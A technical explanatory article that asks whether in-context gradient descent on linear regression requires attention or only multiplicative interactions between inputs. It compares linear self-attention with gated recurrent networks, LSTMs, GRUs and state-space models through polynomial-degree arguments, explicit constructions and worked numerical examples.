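# Does In-Context Gradient Descent Need Attention, or Only Multiplication Between Inputs?

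## In-context linear regression and the question about attention

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve at a task by using examples in its input, without changing its weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends on "chien". A large language model such as GPT-3 continues with "dog". Because the weights are fixed, any adaptation must happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output.

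One account of in-context learning is that the network in effect takes a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, measures the error and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. Researchers first demonstrated the in-context version in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, and credited it to attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier parts of its input. Later work emphasizes multiplication between parts of the input, which some networks without attention layers can also do. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, called the need for attention an open question. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, still describe the comparison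 between transformers and their main recurrent alternatives as largely empirical.

### The regression task

The mechanism is hard to study in natural language. GPT-3's training data included plenty of French, so the two word pairs may only have cued something it had already learned. Lee and colleagues, like others before them, therefore train small models from scratch on artificial tasks where the answer depends only on the prompt.

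In-context linear regression is the standard task of this kind. For each sequence, the experimenter draws a new random weight vector w and some inputs xᵢ, then computes a label yᵢ = w · xᵢ for each input. The network receives the pairs, followed by a query input q, and must output w · q without being given w.

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on this task with 20-dimensional inputs. Its average squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorizing the weight vectors used in training would not explain this accuracy. There were 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even picking the best one for each new prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. So the network runs some learning procedure on the examples, but which one is still an open question.

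Two details of the set-up vary from paper to paper. Some experimenters join xᵢ and yᵢ into one token (the vector that the network reads at one position), while others alternate them, so the network must also match each x with its y. Some score only the final prediction, while Arda and colleagues add noise to the labels and score the network at every position, which penalizes slow improvement over the early examples.

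### One gradient step from zero weights

Take a linear model with weights w and measure its error on the examples by half the sum of squares:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Now start from w = 0. Every guess w · xᵢ is then zero, the gradient reduces to −Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and one step against it with learning rate η gives the new weights w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Applied to the query, these weights predict

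ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

(Many papers divide the loss by the number of examples. That only rescales η.)

The weights w no longer appear in the final line, which is a sum over the examples. Each term is an example's label times the dot product of its input with the query. A network with frozen weights can output this sum if its layers can form the products. A network that does so performs in-context gradient descent, meaning that its forward pass computes the prediction that a gradient step on the examples would have given. Each term multiplies three quantities that all come from the network's input, and how many multiplications the network needs for this is a separate question.

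For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have labels 2 and 1, and the query is (1, 2). The true rule, w = (2, −1), fits both examples and gives 0 on the query. The dot products of the two inputs with the query are 1 and 3, so the sum in the formula is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and one gradient step with η = 0.5 predicts 2.5.

That is a poor answer. A second step starts from the weights (1.5, 0.5), which undershoot the first label by 0.5 and overshoot the second by 1; it moves them to (1.25, 0) and the prediction to 1.25. Ten steps bring it to about 0.27. (The zero weights at the start also predict 0 on this query, but only by luck. They get both examples wrong, and the loss on the examples falls from 2.5 to 0.625 to 0.3125 over the first two steps.)

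Least squares finds the exact weights, (2, −1), in one calculation. It multiplies the same sum Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, here (3, 1), by the inverse of the matrix Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ, which describes how the inputs are spread and how they overlap. Arda and colleagues compare against the best possible predictor for noisy data, which has the same form with an extra term for the noise inside the inverse. A single gradient step from zero is therefore least squares with the inverse matrix replaced by one number, η. The single step works well when there are many evenly spread inputs, but badly in this example, where there are only two and they overlap.

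### Softmax attention and linear self-attention

An attention layer turns each token into three vectors by multiplying it with three trained matrices: a key, a value and a query. To produce an output for a query q, softmax attention takes the dot product of q with every stored key kᵢ, exponentiates these scores, divides each by their total, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

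output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)

Linear self-attention leaves out the exponential and the division, and the raw dot products serve as weights:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

If the keys are xᵢ, the values are yᵢ and the query vector is the query input, the layer computes the gradient-step sum exactly. The matrix that scales the layer's output includes the learning rate.

Softmax attention with the same keys and values gives a different result. On the small example, its weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, and its output is about 1.12. A weighted average of the labels 2 and 1 always lies between them, so with the bare labels as values, no choice of keys and queries would let this layer output 2.5 or the correct 0. The full transformer has other layers and other ways to encode the labels, but the operation that most directly matches the gradient step is attention without the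 softmax, its most distinctive part.

Removing the softmax also lets the layer store past tokens in a single matrix of fixed size, as Irie and Gershman (2025) show in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. Without the exponential, one can regroup the sum as (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q and add up the key-value products before any query arrives. Each new token then adds its product vₜ kₜᵀ to the matrix. In the small example, the matrix has a single row, which is (2, 0) after the first pair and (3, 1) after the second, and the query (1, 2) reads out 5. Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way because each exponential depends on both a key and a query, so the layer has to keep every past key and value. This larger store has a benefit, since Irie and Gershman report that transformers with basic linear attention perform much worse than softmax transformers in practice.

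So "attention" is the name of two rather different things, and one of them is a recurrent network written another way.

### The trained layers of 2022

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) examined whether one linear self-attention layer can compute the gradient step and, as a separate question, whether training leads it to do so. They gave weights with which the layer computes the step exactly. They then trained such a layer from scratch on regression tasks with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared it on 10,000 new tasks with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned. The two methods made almost the same predictions, and those predictions changed with the query in almost the same way.

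Two different algorithms could still agree on typical inputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for a scaling factor that doesn't affect the layer's output, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. When they widened the range of inputs beyond the training range, the layer's error grew just as the gradient step's did, which is hard to explain if the layer was using a different algorithm.

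The match with gradient descent weakens as the models become more like real transformers. Stacks of several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched a modified method that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for their uneven spread. With softmax and the usual normalization, the agreement remained but was weaker. When the experimenters alternated inputs and labels instead of joining them, a two-layer model needed softmax attention in its first layer, apparently to copy each label next to its input, and only the second layer took the gradient step. They could not train a version with linear attention in both layers.

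von Oswald and colleagues called such models mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that run an optimization process of their own in the forward pass. They proposed the mechanism as a hypothesis about transformers in general, though they expected their results on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

### Networks that carry a state

The alternatives to attention in this debate are recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a state, which is a fixed-size set of numbers. Each token changes the state (the write), and the network computes its output from the state, often together with the current token (the read). The architectures differ mainly in whether they multiply one input-dependent quantity by another.

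The vanilla RNN does not multiply inputs together. Its update is sₜ = tanh(A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ), where A and B are fixed after training. It adds a weighted copy of the old state to a weighted copy of the input and squashes the result. It is also hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps. Irie and Gershman say that nobody in machine learning now uses it in this form.

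The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates. A gate multiplies a signal elementwise by another signal, here numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output. One gate controls how much of the old state the network keeps, another how much new content it adds, and a third how much of the state it outputs. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is simpler. One gate blends the old state with a candidate for the new one, another controls how much of the old state enters that candidate, and there is no output gate.

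State-space models, or SSMs, drop the squashing function, so their state evolves linearly. The early S4 uses the same recurrence matrices at every step, while the later Mamba makes them depend on the input, which reintroduces multiplication. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies a simplified relative, the gated linear recurrent network. Its state also evolves linearly, and the gates before and after the recurrence each multiply two linear functions of the same signal. With suitable weights, the network reproduces linear self-attention exactly.

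### What the question could mean

The question of whether in-context gradient descent needs attention can refer to several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The strongest claim is that attention is necessary, meaning that no network without an attention layer can carry out the step. A single counterexample would refute it, and gated recurrent networks built for the purpose are the obvious candidates. A defender can reply that such a network is really a form of attention, as the title of Zucchet and colleagues' paper rather suggests. But then "attention" means any mechanism that sums key-value products and multiplies the sum by a query, and the disagreement is only about how to define the word. It seems more useful to ask which operations the algorithm needs.

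A different claim is that the network needs explicit multiplicative units, meaning a built-in operation that multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. This claim also fails if the network can be any size. The one-step formula contains products, but ordinary tanh units can approximate them. A product is a difference of squares, ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²], and enough tanh units can approximate a square as closely as one likes over a limited range. The claim could still hold for exact computation, or for networks of reasonable size.

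The most modest claim is that multiplicative units only make the algorithm easier to learn. This is a claim about inductive bias, an architecture's tendency to learn some of the solutions it can represent more readily than others, so training runs can settle it but a construction cannot. Zucchet and colleagues, for example, found weights with which a single LSTM layer implements linear self-attention closely, though not exactly, because its squashing functions still have some effect. Yet when they trained LSTMs to imitate such a layer, gradient descent did not find a solution of that kind. Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, instead design a recurrent network with the required products built in.

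All of these claims are about one algorithm, but much of the evidence people bring to them is about the task, which a model can do with a different algorithm. Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with several simple methods, including one that averages the products yᵢ xᵢ and takes the dot product with the query. That is the one-step formula with η set to one over the number of examples. It did far worse than the transformer, which came close to least squares. A model that solves the task this well is not taking a single plain gradient step. It might be taking many, or doing something else. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers improve at the faster rate of methods that also use the curvature of the loss. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) finds that transformers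 move between several regression algorithms depending on the size of the model and the noise in the data.

The same caution applies to networks without attention. Lee and colleagues found that all thirteen architectures they tested, including the vanilla RNN, could learn simple versions of linear regression and two other tasks in context. This is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is unique to transformers, but it doesn't show what the vanilla RNN was computing. Zucchet and colleagues compared LSTMs, GRUs and a modern linear recurrent layer on in-context regression. The GRU had the lowest error, below what one gradient step achieves, even though by their analysis it is the only one of the three that cannot implement linear self-attention with any number of layers.

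## How many multiplications a gradient step needs

Written out in coordinates, the one-step prediction is a sum of terms η yᵢ xᵢₐ qₐ, where a runs over the coordinates of the input. Each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so the prediction is a polynomial of degree three. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. The learning rate is a constant and does not count.)

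Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, show that a linear self-attention layer on this task is a linear function of cubic features, where each feature is an entry of the query times an entry of the average of yᵢxᵢ. They point out that linear attention is therefore a nonlinear model.

A network can build the triple product from two bilinear operations, meaning operations that are linear in each of two arguments. The write multiplies yᵢ by xᵢ and adds the result to a running sum, and the read multiplies that sum by q. The term "second-order", which people sometimes use for layers that multiply two inputs, fits the write alone or the read alone. The two in sequence are third-degree. (This sense of the term has nothing to do with second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the loss.)

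The gated linear recurrent network of Zucchet and colleagues has a gate on each side of its recurrence, so its output can reach degree four in the inputs, one more than linear attention needs. In their construction, the input gate multiplies the query by a constant 1, which keeps the total degree at three.

### Why degree two is not enough

If a network is linear apart from one multiplication, its output is a polynomial of degree two or less in the prompt. Suppose that the labels have no noise, that the rule w, the query q and the inputs xᵢ are independent, and that each is as likely to take any value as its negative. Then no such polynomial has a lower average squared error than always predicting zero. This follows from an elementary sign-flipping argument made here, not from a published theorem. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use similar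 sign flips to prove a different result.

Take a monomial m, a single product of entries from the prompt, and consider the average of m times the correct answer, w · q. Replacing one of the random vectors by its negative can't change this average, because both versions are equally likely. So if the replacement reverses the sign of m (w · q), the average equals its own negative and must be zero. Three replacements are enough:

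- Flip w. The answer and all the labels change sign, while the inputs and the query stay as they were. The average can be nonzero only if m contains an odd number of labels.
- Flip q. The answer changes sign, so m must also contain an odd number of query entries.
- Flip one input xᵢ. Its label changes sign with it, but the answer does not. So m must contain an even number of factors from each example, counting both its input entries and its label.

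A monomial of degree two or less that passes the tests for w and q has the form yᵢqₐ. It contains only one factor from example i, so it fails the remaining test. Every polynomial p of degree two or less is a sum of such uncorrelated monomials, and its error is therefore

E[(p − w · q)²] = E[p²] + E[(w · q)²]

which is never below the error of predicting zero. The smallest monomials that pass all the tests have the form yᵢ xᵢₐ q_b, and the terms of the one-step formula are of this kind.

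The result depends on the inputs being symmetric. If every input were 1, each label would equal w, and the single multiplication yᵢq would give the exact answer. Symmetric label noise does not affect the result, because the sign of the noise can be flipped together with that of w or xᵢ.

A linear recurrence without gates therefore gains nothing on this task, and neither does one with a single bilinear gate, whether the gate comes before or after the recurrence. The argument doesn't cover a vanilla RNN, because tanh is not a polynomial. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) also analyzes in-context regression by degree, but for kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity. There too, the only task-related term below degree three is a constant.

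A degree-three predictor can make some real progress, but not much. Suppose the entries of w, q and the inputs are independent standard normals, with N examples in D dimensions. Further symmetries of the same sort then show that the best cubic predictor is the one-step formula with η = 1/(N + D + 1). Its error is (D + 1)/(N + D + 1) times the error of predicting zero. Zhang and colleagues find that training a linear attention layer on such data ends at the same formula, and *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a one-layer linear transformer gets the same learning rate.

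For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the ratio is 21/61, or about 0.34. No cubic polynomial comes close to the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues' transformer reached on the same scale.

### What a second step adds

Write b for the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and S for the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The first step gives the weights ηb, and a second step moves them to

w₂ = 2ηb − η²Sb

In the previous section's example, b is (3, 1), S has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Sb is (7, 4). With η = 0.5, the formula gives (3, 1) − (1.75, 1) = (1.25, 0), as before.

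So the second step needs a new kind of product, between an input and itself. S is the matrix that least squares inverts. Both S and b have degree two in the examples, so the prediction w₂ · q has degree five. Each further step multiplies by S again, so k steps give degree 2k + 1. The ten steps that brought the small example's prediction down to about 0.27 make a polynomial of degree 21. Exact least squares involves division, so it is not a polynomial, but the steps converge to it if the learning rate is small enough.

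The query contributes only one of these factors, however many steps there are, and the extra multiplications are all used to compute the weights. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) similarly proves that in a stack of linear attention layers, each layer's output remains a linear function of the token's original input, with coefficients that can depend nonlinearly on the context.

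*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for regression with one input variable, in which stacked linear attention layers approximately match two gradient steps when there are many examples. The construction involves the variance of the inputs and their covariance with the labels, which are the one-dimensional counterparts of S and b after centring and averaging.

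Each linear attention layer multiplies three quantities that are linear in the previous layer's output, so it can triple the degree. Two layers can therefore reach degree nine, the degree of four gradient steps, though weights that compute those steps may not exist. This limit is consistent with von Oswald and colleagues' finding that trained stacks outperformed the same number of plain steps. If each layer takes one plain step, the stack has to be deep when the inputs are unevenly spread. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) gives a number of steps proportional to the condition number of S, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The paper on chain of thought proves that a one-layer linear transformer can also carry out many steps if it runs repeatedly and writes intermediate results back into its input.

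Correcting for uneven spread takes fewer multiplications when the spread is the same in every prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that the weights of a single trained layer then contain an approximate inverse of the average input covariance. The weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, so the prediction remains cubic. However, the correction is fitted to the training distribution and will not adapt to a prompt whose inputs have a different spread.

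Trained networks can also fail for lack of polynomial degree. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers with bilinear feed-forward layers, where one such layer produces features of degree two and a second produces features of degree up to four. In an experiment with ten-layer models and a cubic target function, a model with sparse weights in those layers learned the quadratic features from the examples but not the cubic function, because the sparse layers could not combine features into higher degrees.

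### The parts of attention

With the multiplications counted, one can take attention apart and see which pieces the step uses.

| Part | Softmax attention | Linear self-attention | Gated linear recurrence | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product write (value times key) | No separate write | Yes | Yes | Uses it |
| Product read (times the query) | Yes, inside the exponential | Yes | Yes | Uses it |
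| Softmax | Yes | No | No | Does not use it |
| Stored tokens | Yes | Not needed | No | Does not use them |

Softmax attention also multiplies twice, but in a different order. It multiplies each key by the query, then multiplies the resulting weight by the value. The layer can regroup the products and multiply each key by its value first only if the exponential is removed.

A softmax layer can still approximate the step if its scores are small, because exp(s) is roughly 1 + s for a small score s, which makes the softmax almost linear. Attention layers usually run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. If one head uses scores s and another uses −s, subtracting their outputs cancels the constant part and leaves approximately the gradient-step sum, with the mean label subtracted from each label.

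### Linear attention under another name?

Some papers on recurrent networks support the objection that a gated network is really a form of attention. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some recurrent networks may be implementing "attention under the hood". Tian and colleagues present their design as a linear recurrent network, with no softmax and a window of only three tokens, yet they call its mechanism "windowed cross-product self-attention". And if two networks compute the same function by the same sequence of products and sums, it is hard to see why it matters whether we say that only one of them has attention.

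One could reply that multiplication between inputs is the more general idea and came before attention. In the lecture *Learning Multiplicative Interactions*, four years before the transformer, Hinton (2013) used the term "multiplicative interactions" for multiplying two variables to provide the input to a third. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki et al., 2020) traces such operations back to the 1980s and treats attention as one of several examples, alongside gates. Attention is then a special case of multiplication between inputs, but which idea came first doesn't determine what the algorithm needs.

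The bigger problem is that the objection can make the original claim impossible to refute. The one-step formula is a sum of values weighted by key-query products. If computing that function is enough to count as attention, any network that takes the step has attention by definition, even one made entirely of tanh units. The narrower definition from earlier, an explicit sum of key-value products multiplied by a query, includes gated networks and reduces the claim to saying that the step needs two multiplications and a sum. If attention also requires a softmax or a store of past tokens, the claim is false.

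The objection is partly right. A gated network that has learned this solution has the same fixed-size memory as linear attention, and the same limits. Such a network is not evidence that recurrence has a different method of its own.

### Multiplying with ordinary units

Ordinary units can approximate a product, as noted earlier. Lin and colleagues show that four are enough for the product of u and v, each applying a smooth nonlinear function s to a weighted sum:

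uv ≈ [s(u + v + b) + s(−u − v + b) − s(u − v + b) − s(−u + v + b)] / (4 s″(b))

Adding the values of s at two points equally far on either side of b cancels the odd powers, leaving mostly a constant and a square. The formula subtracts one such sum from another, which removes the constant and leaves the same difference of squares as before, equal to 4uv. Because the formula also divides by the second derivative s″(b), the bias b must be chosen so that s″(b) is not zero. For tanh, this rules out b = 0.

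With tanh, b = 0.5, u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the four units give about 0.0191, against a true product of 0.02. The relative error grows roughly with u² + v², so the approximation fails for larger inputs. For u = 2 and v = 1, it gives about 0.15 instead of 2. Dividing both inputs by 10 and multiplying the result by 100 improves this to 1.91. Dividing the inputs by a larger factor can make the result as accurate as needed without adding units, but the output weights grow with the square of that factor and magnify any noise in the units. Lin and colleagues note that practical training cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, though they consider a factor of about ten enough for reasonable accuracy.

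*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives another construction, which builds a product from three approximate squares using the identity uv = ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²].

A whole gradient step needs a modest number of units. Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, so a triple product takes eight. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions there are 800 triple products, which would take 6,400 units to compute separately. Doing the write first and the read after the sum takes 800 + 20 products of two numbers, at four units each, or 3,280 units. A recurrent network can reuse its write units at every example, so it needs only 160, apart from the units that store the sum and pass values along.

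Jayakumar and colleagues ask what explicit multiplication adds, given that ordinary networks can already approximate any continuous function. Their multiplicative layer combines two inputs x and z as

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

where W is a three-dimensional array of trained numbers. In effect z generates a weight matrix, which the layer then applies to x. The read in the gradient step has this form, with the state in the role of z and the query in the role of x. A gate is the special case where the generated matrix is diagonal.

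They prove that networks of such layers can represent strictly more functions exactly than ordinary networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they cannot represent a product exactly. They acknowledge that this result matters little by itself, since adding some exotic nonlinearity would also enlarge the set of functions. Their more practical evidence is a count of the parameters needed to learn simple functions to a fixed accuracy. For dot products and gating, the count seemed to grow exponentially with the dimension in ordinary networks with one hidden layer, but only quadratically in multiplicative ones.

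That exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the four-unit construction, which computes a d-dimensional dot product with 4d smooth units. ReLU units lack the smooth curvature that construction relies on, so they need more units per product, but still not exponentially many in d. The measurement therefore probably reflects what training found, and it is better evidence about what ordinary networks learn than about what they can represent.

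Finding the right products could well be the hard part. A prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions contains 860 numbers, which can form about 106 million cubic monomials. The gradient step uses 800 of them, all with the same coefficient. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that methods which only fit weights to fixed features need at least on the order of d^D samples to learn degree-D functions of a few unknown variables among d. The bound does not cover networks that learn their own features, but it shows why building in the pattern of products helps. A linear attention layer applies the same key, value and query matrices to every example, so it doesn't have to learn the products separately for each one.

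Jayakumar and colleagues also tested learning more directly, by training one network on many small regression tasks at once, with straight lines or sine waves as targets. Giving an ordinary network the task's identity as an extra input did not help, and neither did giving it a separate output for each task. A multiplicative layer that combined the task's identity with the input learned both kinds of function better and from less data, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. Because the network was given each task's identity and did not have to infer it from examples, the experiment is more relevant to the read than to the write. Jayakumar and colleagues also found that ordinary networks learn simple addition more easily, and they do not claim that multiplicative layers are better in general.

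## Recurrent networks built to compute the gradient step

A linear recurrence with a gate on each side has enough multiplications to compute the gradient step, but its weights must be set so that it multiplies the right quantities. Zucchet and colleagues give such weights for any linear self-attention layer, including one that computes the gradient step.

### The construction

Let zₜ be the token at step t, a vector of d numbers with a constant 1 appended. The network computes

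hₜ = λ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (A zₜ) ⊙ (B zₜ)

oₜ = D [(E hₜ) ⊙ (F hₜ)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, hₜ is the state and oₜ is the output. The matrices A, B, D, E and F and the decay factors λ stay fixed after training. A unit with decay 1 adds up everything it receives, while a unit with decay 0 holds only what the current token sends it.

To reproduce linear self-attention, the network works in four stages:

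1. The input gate multiplies each entry of the value by each entry of the key. For each of these products, a row of A picks out the value entry and the same row of B picks out the key entry. The gate also multiplies each entry of the query by the constant 1, which leaves it unchanged.
2. Units with decay 1 sum the key-value products over the sequence, and units with decay 0 hold the current query.
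3. The output gate multiplies each stored sum by the query entry that belongs to it.
4. The readout matrix D adds up the results, which gives (Σ v kᵀ) q.

No stage is approximate, so a finite network matches the attention layer on every input.

The small regression example from earlier needs only four units. Each token contains the two inputs and their label. The query token's label is zero, so it adds nothing to the sums.

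| Token (x₁, x₂, y) | Units with decay 1 | Units with decay 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2, 0), the query | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

After the query token, the output gate computes the products 3 × 1 and 1 × 2. The readout adds them to get 5, then multiplies the sum by the learning rate of 0.5, which gives a prediction of 2.5, as before.

### The cost in units and weights

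For a general attention layer, the construction needs d² units for the key-value products and d for the query, or 20 units when d = 4. A more compact version comes from writing the layer's output as

W_V (Σ z zᵀ) W_Kᵀ W_Q zₜ

where W_V, W_K and W_Q are the value, key and query matrices. The network can store the sum in the middle instead of the key-value products. That matrix is symmetric, so the entries on and above its diagonal are enough, and the count falls to d(d + 1)/2 + d, or 14 units when d = 4. Zucchet and colleagues give this as the minimum when the value matrix is invertible.

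The number of weights in the recurrent network is of order d⁴, compared with 3d² for attention, because each of the two matrices in the output gate has d² rows and d² + d columns. With every matrix full, the original construction has 924 parameters for d = 4, while attention has 48. Zucchet and colleagues call their work partly a negative result for this reason.

A side gate makes the network smaller. It multiplies the state directly by a linear function of the current token, so the network no longer needs units to hold the query or wide matrices to select parts of the state. The total then grows as d³ and is 272 for d = 4.

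The gated network needs more weights than linear attention but not more memory, since both carry a d × d matrix from step to step. Linear attention has the outer product of value and key built in. The gated network treats the same matrix as a flat list of numbers, and its general-purpose gates have a weight for every possible connection, although the construction sets most of these weights to zero.

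For regression with a single label, the network needs far fewer parameters than the fourth power suggests. The value matrix only has to pick out the label, and Zucchet and colleagues show that the network can use fewer units when the attention matrices have lower rank (meaning they use fewer independent directions). With 20 inputs and one label, 40 units are enough, instead of the general recipe's 462. This reduces the parameters from about 438,000 to about 3,400, compared with 1,323 for attention. With f inputs and f labels, however, the gradient step requires storing f² sums, and the output gate again needs on the order of f⁴ weights.

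### Which existing layers can do the same

The network above is simplified. Zucchet and colleagues also work out how many layers of more familiar networks would reproduce linear self-attention. One of these networks is the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which has a linear recurrence followed by a sigmoid gate.

| Type of layer | Layers needed | Where it multiplies value by key | Where it multiplies by the query |
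|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | 2 | Output gate of the lower layer | Output gate of the upper layer |
| LRU with an added input gate | 1 | Input gate | Output gate |
| Mamba (simplified) | 1 | Input-dependent input matrix | Input-dependent output matrix or side gate |
| LSTM | 1 | Gate on new content | Output gate |
| GRU | No number is enough | Nowhere suitable | Not applicable |
| LRU with ordinary hidden layers for gates | No number is enough | Nowhere | Nowhere |

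The table concerns exact equivalence, but the argument for the LRU and the LSTM treats the squashing functions as linear, which is exact only in the limit of small inputs. Near zero, a sigmoid σ(s) is about ½ + s/4, so a sigmoid gate applied to a signal r gives about r/2 + sr/4. A companion unit with its gate fixed at ½ computes r/2, which a later layer subtracts to leave about sr/4.

Zucchet and colleagues set all the LSTM's weights on the previous output to zero and give the forget gate, which controls how much of the old state remains, a bias high enough to keep it at 1. Each cell then sums whatever it receives. The candidate for new content carries the key, the input gate that multiplies it carries the value, and the output gate carries the query. Because the output gate multiplies the state by a function of the current token, the LSTM needs no units to hold the query.

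Both of these gates add an unwanted ½. The readout can cancel the extra terms if, for example, the network has four copies of each cell, with the value switched on or off in one gate and the query switched on or off in the other. The weights into the cells also have to be small, to keep the tanh functions nearly linear. On the small example, eight cells with input weights of 0.1 give about 4.85 instead of 5, and the readout has to magnify their outputs 16,000 times. Input weights ten times smaller would cut the error about a hundredfold, but the readout would have to magnify the outputs 16 million times.

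The GRU updates its state by

hₜ = (1 − u) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + u ⊙ h̃ₜ

where u is a gate and h̃ₜ is the candidate for the new state. To write a key-value product, u would have to carry the value while h̃ₜ carries the key. But then the value also determines how much of the old sum survives. Perfect memory requires u = 0, and then nothing new enters. This is why the table has no number for the GRU, although Zucchet and colleagues make an exception in a footnote for a GRU without its tanh.

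This argument rules out an exact product, but the LSTM's products are also approximate. If the GRU's gate u stays near 0.001, the old sum shrinks by only about a thousandth at each step, and small variations in u can still carry the label. The GRU's other gate, which multiplies the old state inside the candidate, can carry the query. One GRU layer set up this way, with input weights of 0.1 and companion units to cancel unwanted terms, gives about 4.98 on the small example after its output is multiplied by two million. So for the gradient step, the GRU and the LSTM differ less than they appear to in the table. Ordinary hidden layers can likewise approximate products with Lin and colleagues' four-unit formula, so the last row of the table also applies only to exact products.

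The simplified gated network computes the gradient step exactly without softmax attention or a store of past tokens, so neither is necessary. The LSTM and GRU settings show only that suitable weights exist, and training seems unlikely to produce weights in the thousands or millions.

### Pairing neighbouring tokens

In all the regression examples so far, each input has shared a token with its label. If inputs and labels alternate as separate tokens, a gate that multiplies two functions of the current token cannot form yᵢ xᵢ, because the two factors are never in the same token. In von Oswald and colleagues' transformer, a softmax layer apparently brought them together.

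A recurrent solution comes from Sushma, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Models Can Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Its current version is *Learning in the Recurrent State*, the paper by Tian and colleagues mentioned earlier, which calls the design GRIL. Each step sees a window of three tokens, namely an input xₜ, its label yₜ and the next input xₜ₊₁, and the window then moves forward by two. The write and read are

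Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + yₜ xₜᵀ

oₜ = (η/t) Zₜ xₜ₊₁

Here t is the number of examples, so the learning rate η applies to the average loss. The next input is the query, and the network predicts its label before that label enters the state.

The network can learn to form this product. If the three tokens are the columns of a matrix Mₜ, the general update adds Mₜ C Mₜᵀ to the state, where C is a trained 3 × 3 matrix. When C has a 1 in the row for the label and the column for the input, and zeros elsewhere, the update is yₜ xₜᵀ. A trained vector selects the query. With a window of one token, the design reduces to ordinary linear self-attention.

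When inputs and labels each have f entries, Sushma and colleagues' network needs on the order of f² parameters, the same order as the number of weights in the regression problem. Writing the gradient step as attention and then converting the attention into a gated network requires on the order of f⁴ parameters. Sushma and colleagues' network needs fewer because it has the outer product built in, as attention does.

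The network sums the contributions of all the examples in its state and applies them only when it reads the state. Each contribution is therefore a gradient at the same starting weights, and the result is a batch gradient step. Delta-rule layers instead correct the state after every token.

To take more steps, Sushma and colleagues stack layers and give each one a second sum, Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ. For a single label, the two sums are the b and S of the earlier formula for a second step, and each layer computes

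wₗ = wₗ₋₁ − η (S wₗ₋₁ − b)

(Here η includes the division by the number of examples.) Neither sum depends on the layer, so a network could compute both once and then apply the same block repeatedly, as long as each repetition has access to the current result and either the original examples or their sums.

If only the prediction matters, the repetitions can update the query instead of the weights. The query starts as p₀ = q, and each step computes pₖ₊₁ = pₖ − ηS pₖ. After L steps the prediction is η b · (p₀ + … + p_{L−1}). In the small example, p₀ is (1, 2) and p₁ is (−1, 0.5). Their sum is (0, 2.5), its dot product with b = (3, 1) is 2.5, and multiplying by η = 0.5 gives 1.25, the two-step prediction found earlier. Each further step takes on the order of f² operations, regardless of prompt length. Sushma and colleagues describe this looped version but have not tested it.

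### Gating or the windowed product?

The two versions of the paper emphasise different key features. The original abstract credits "input- and output-gating", which many recurrent networks already have. The current version credits the more specific feature of multiplying neighbouring tokens within a short window. The original design already included this window, as a "small tweak" to standard gating.

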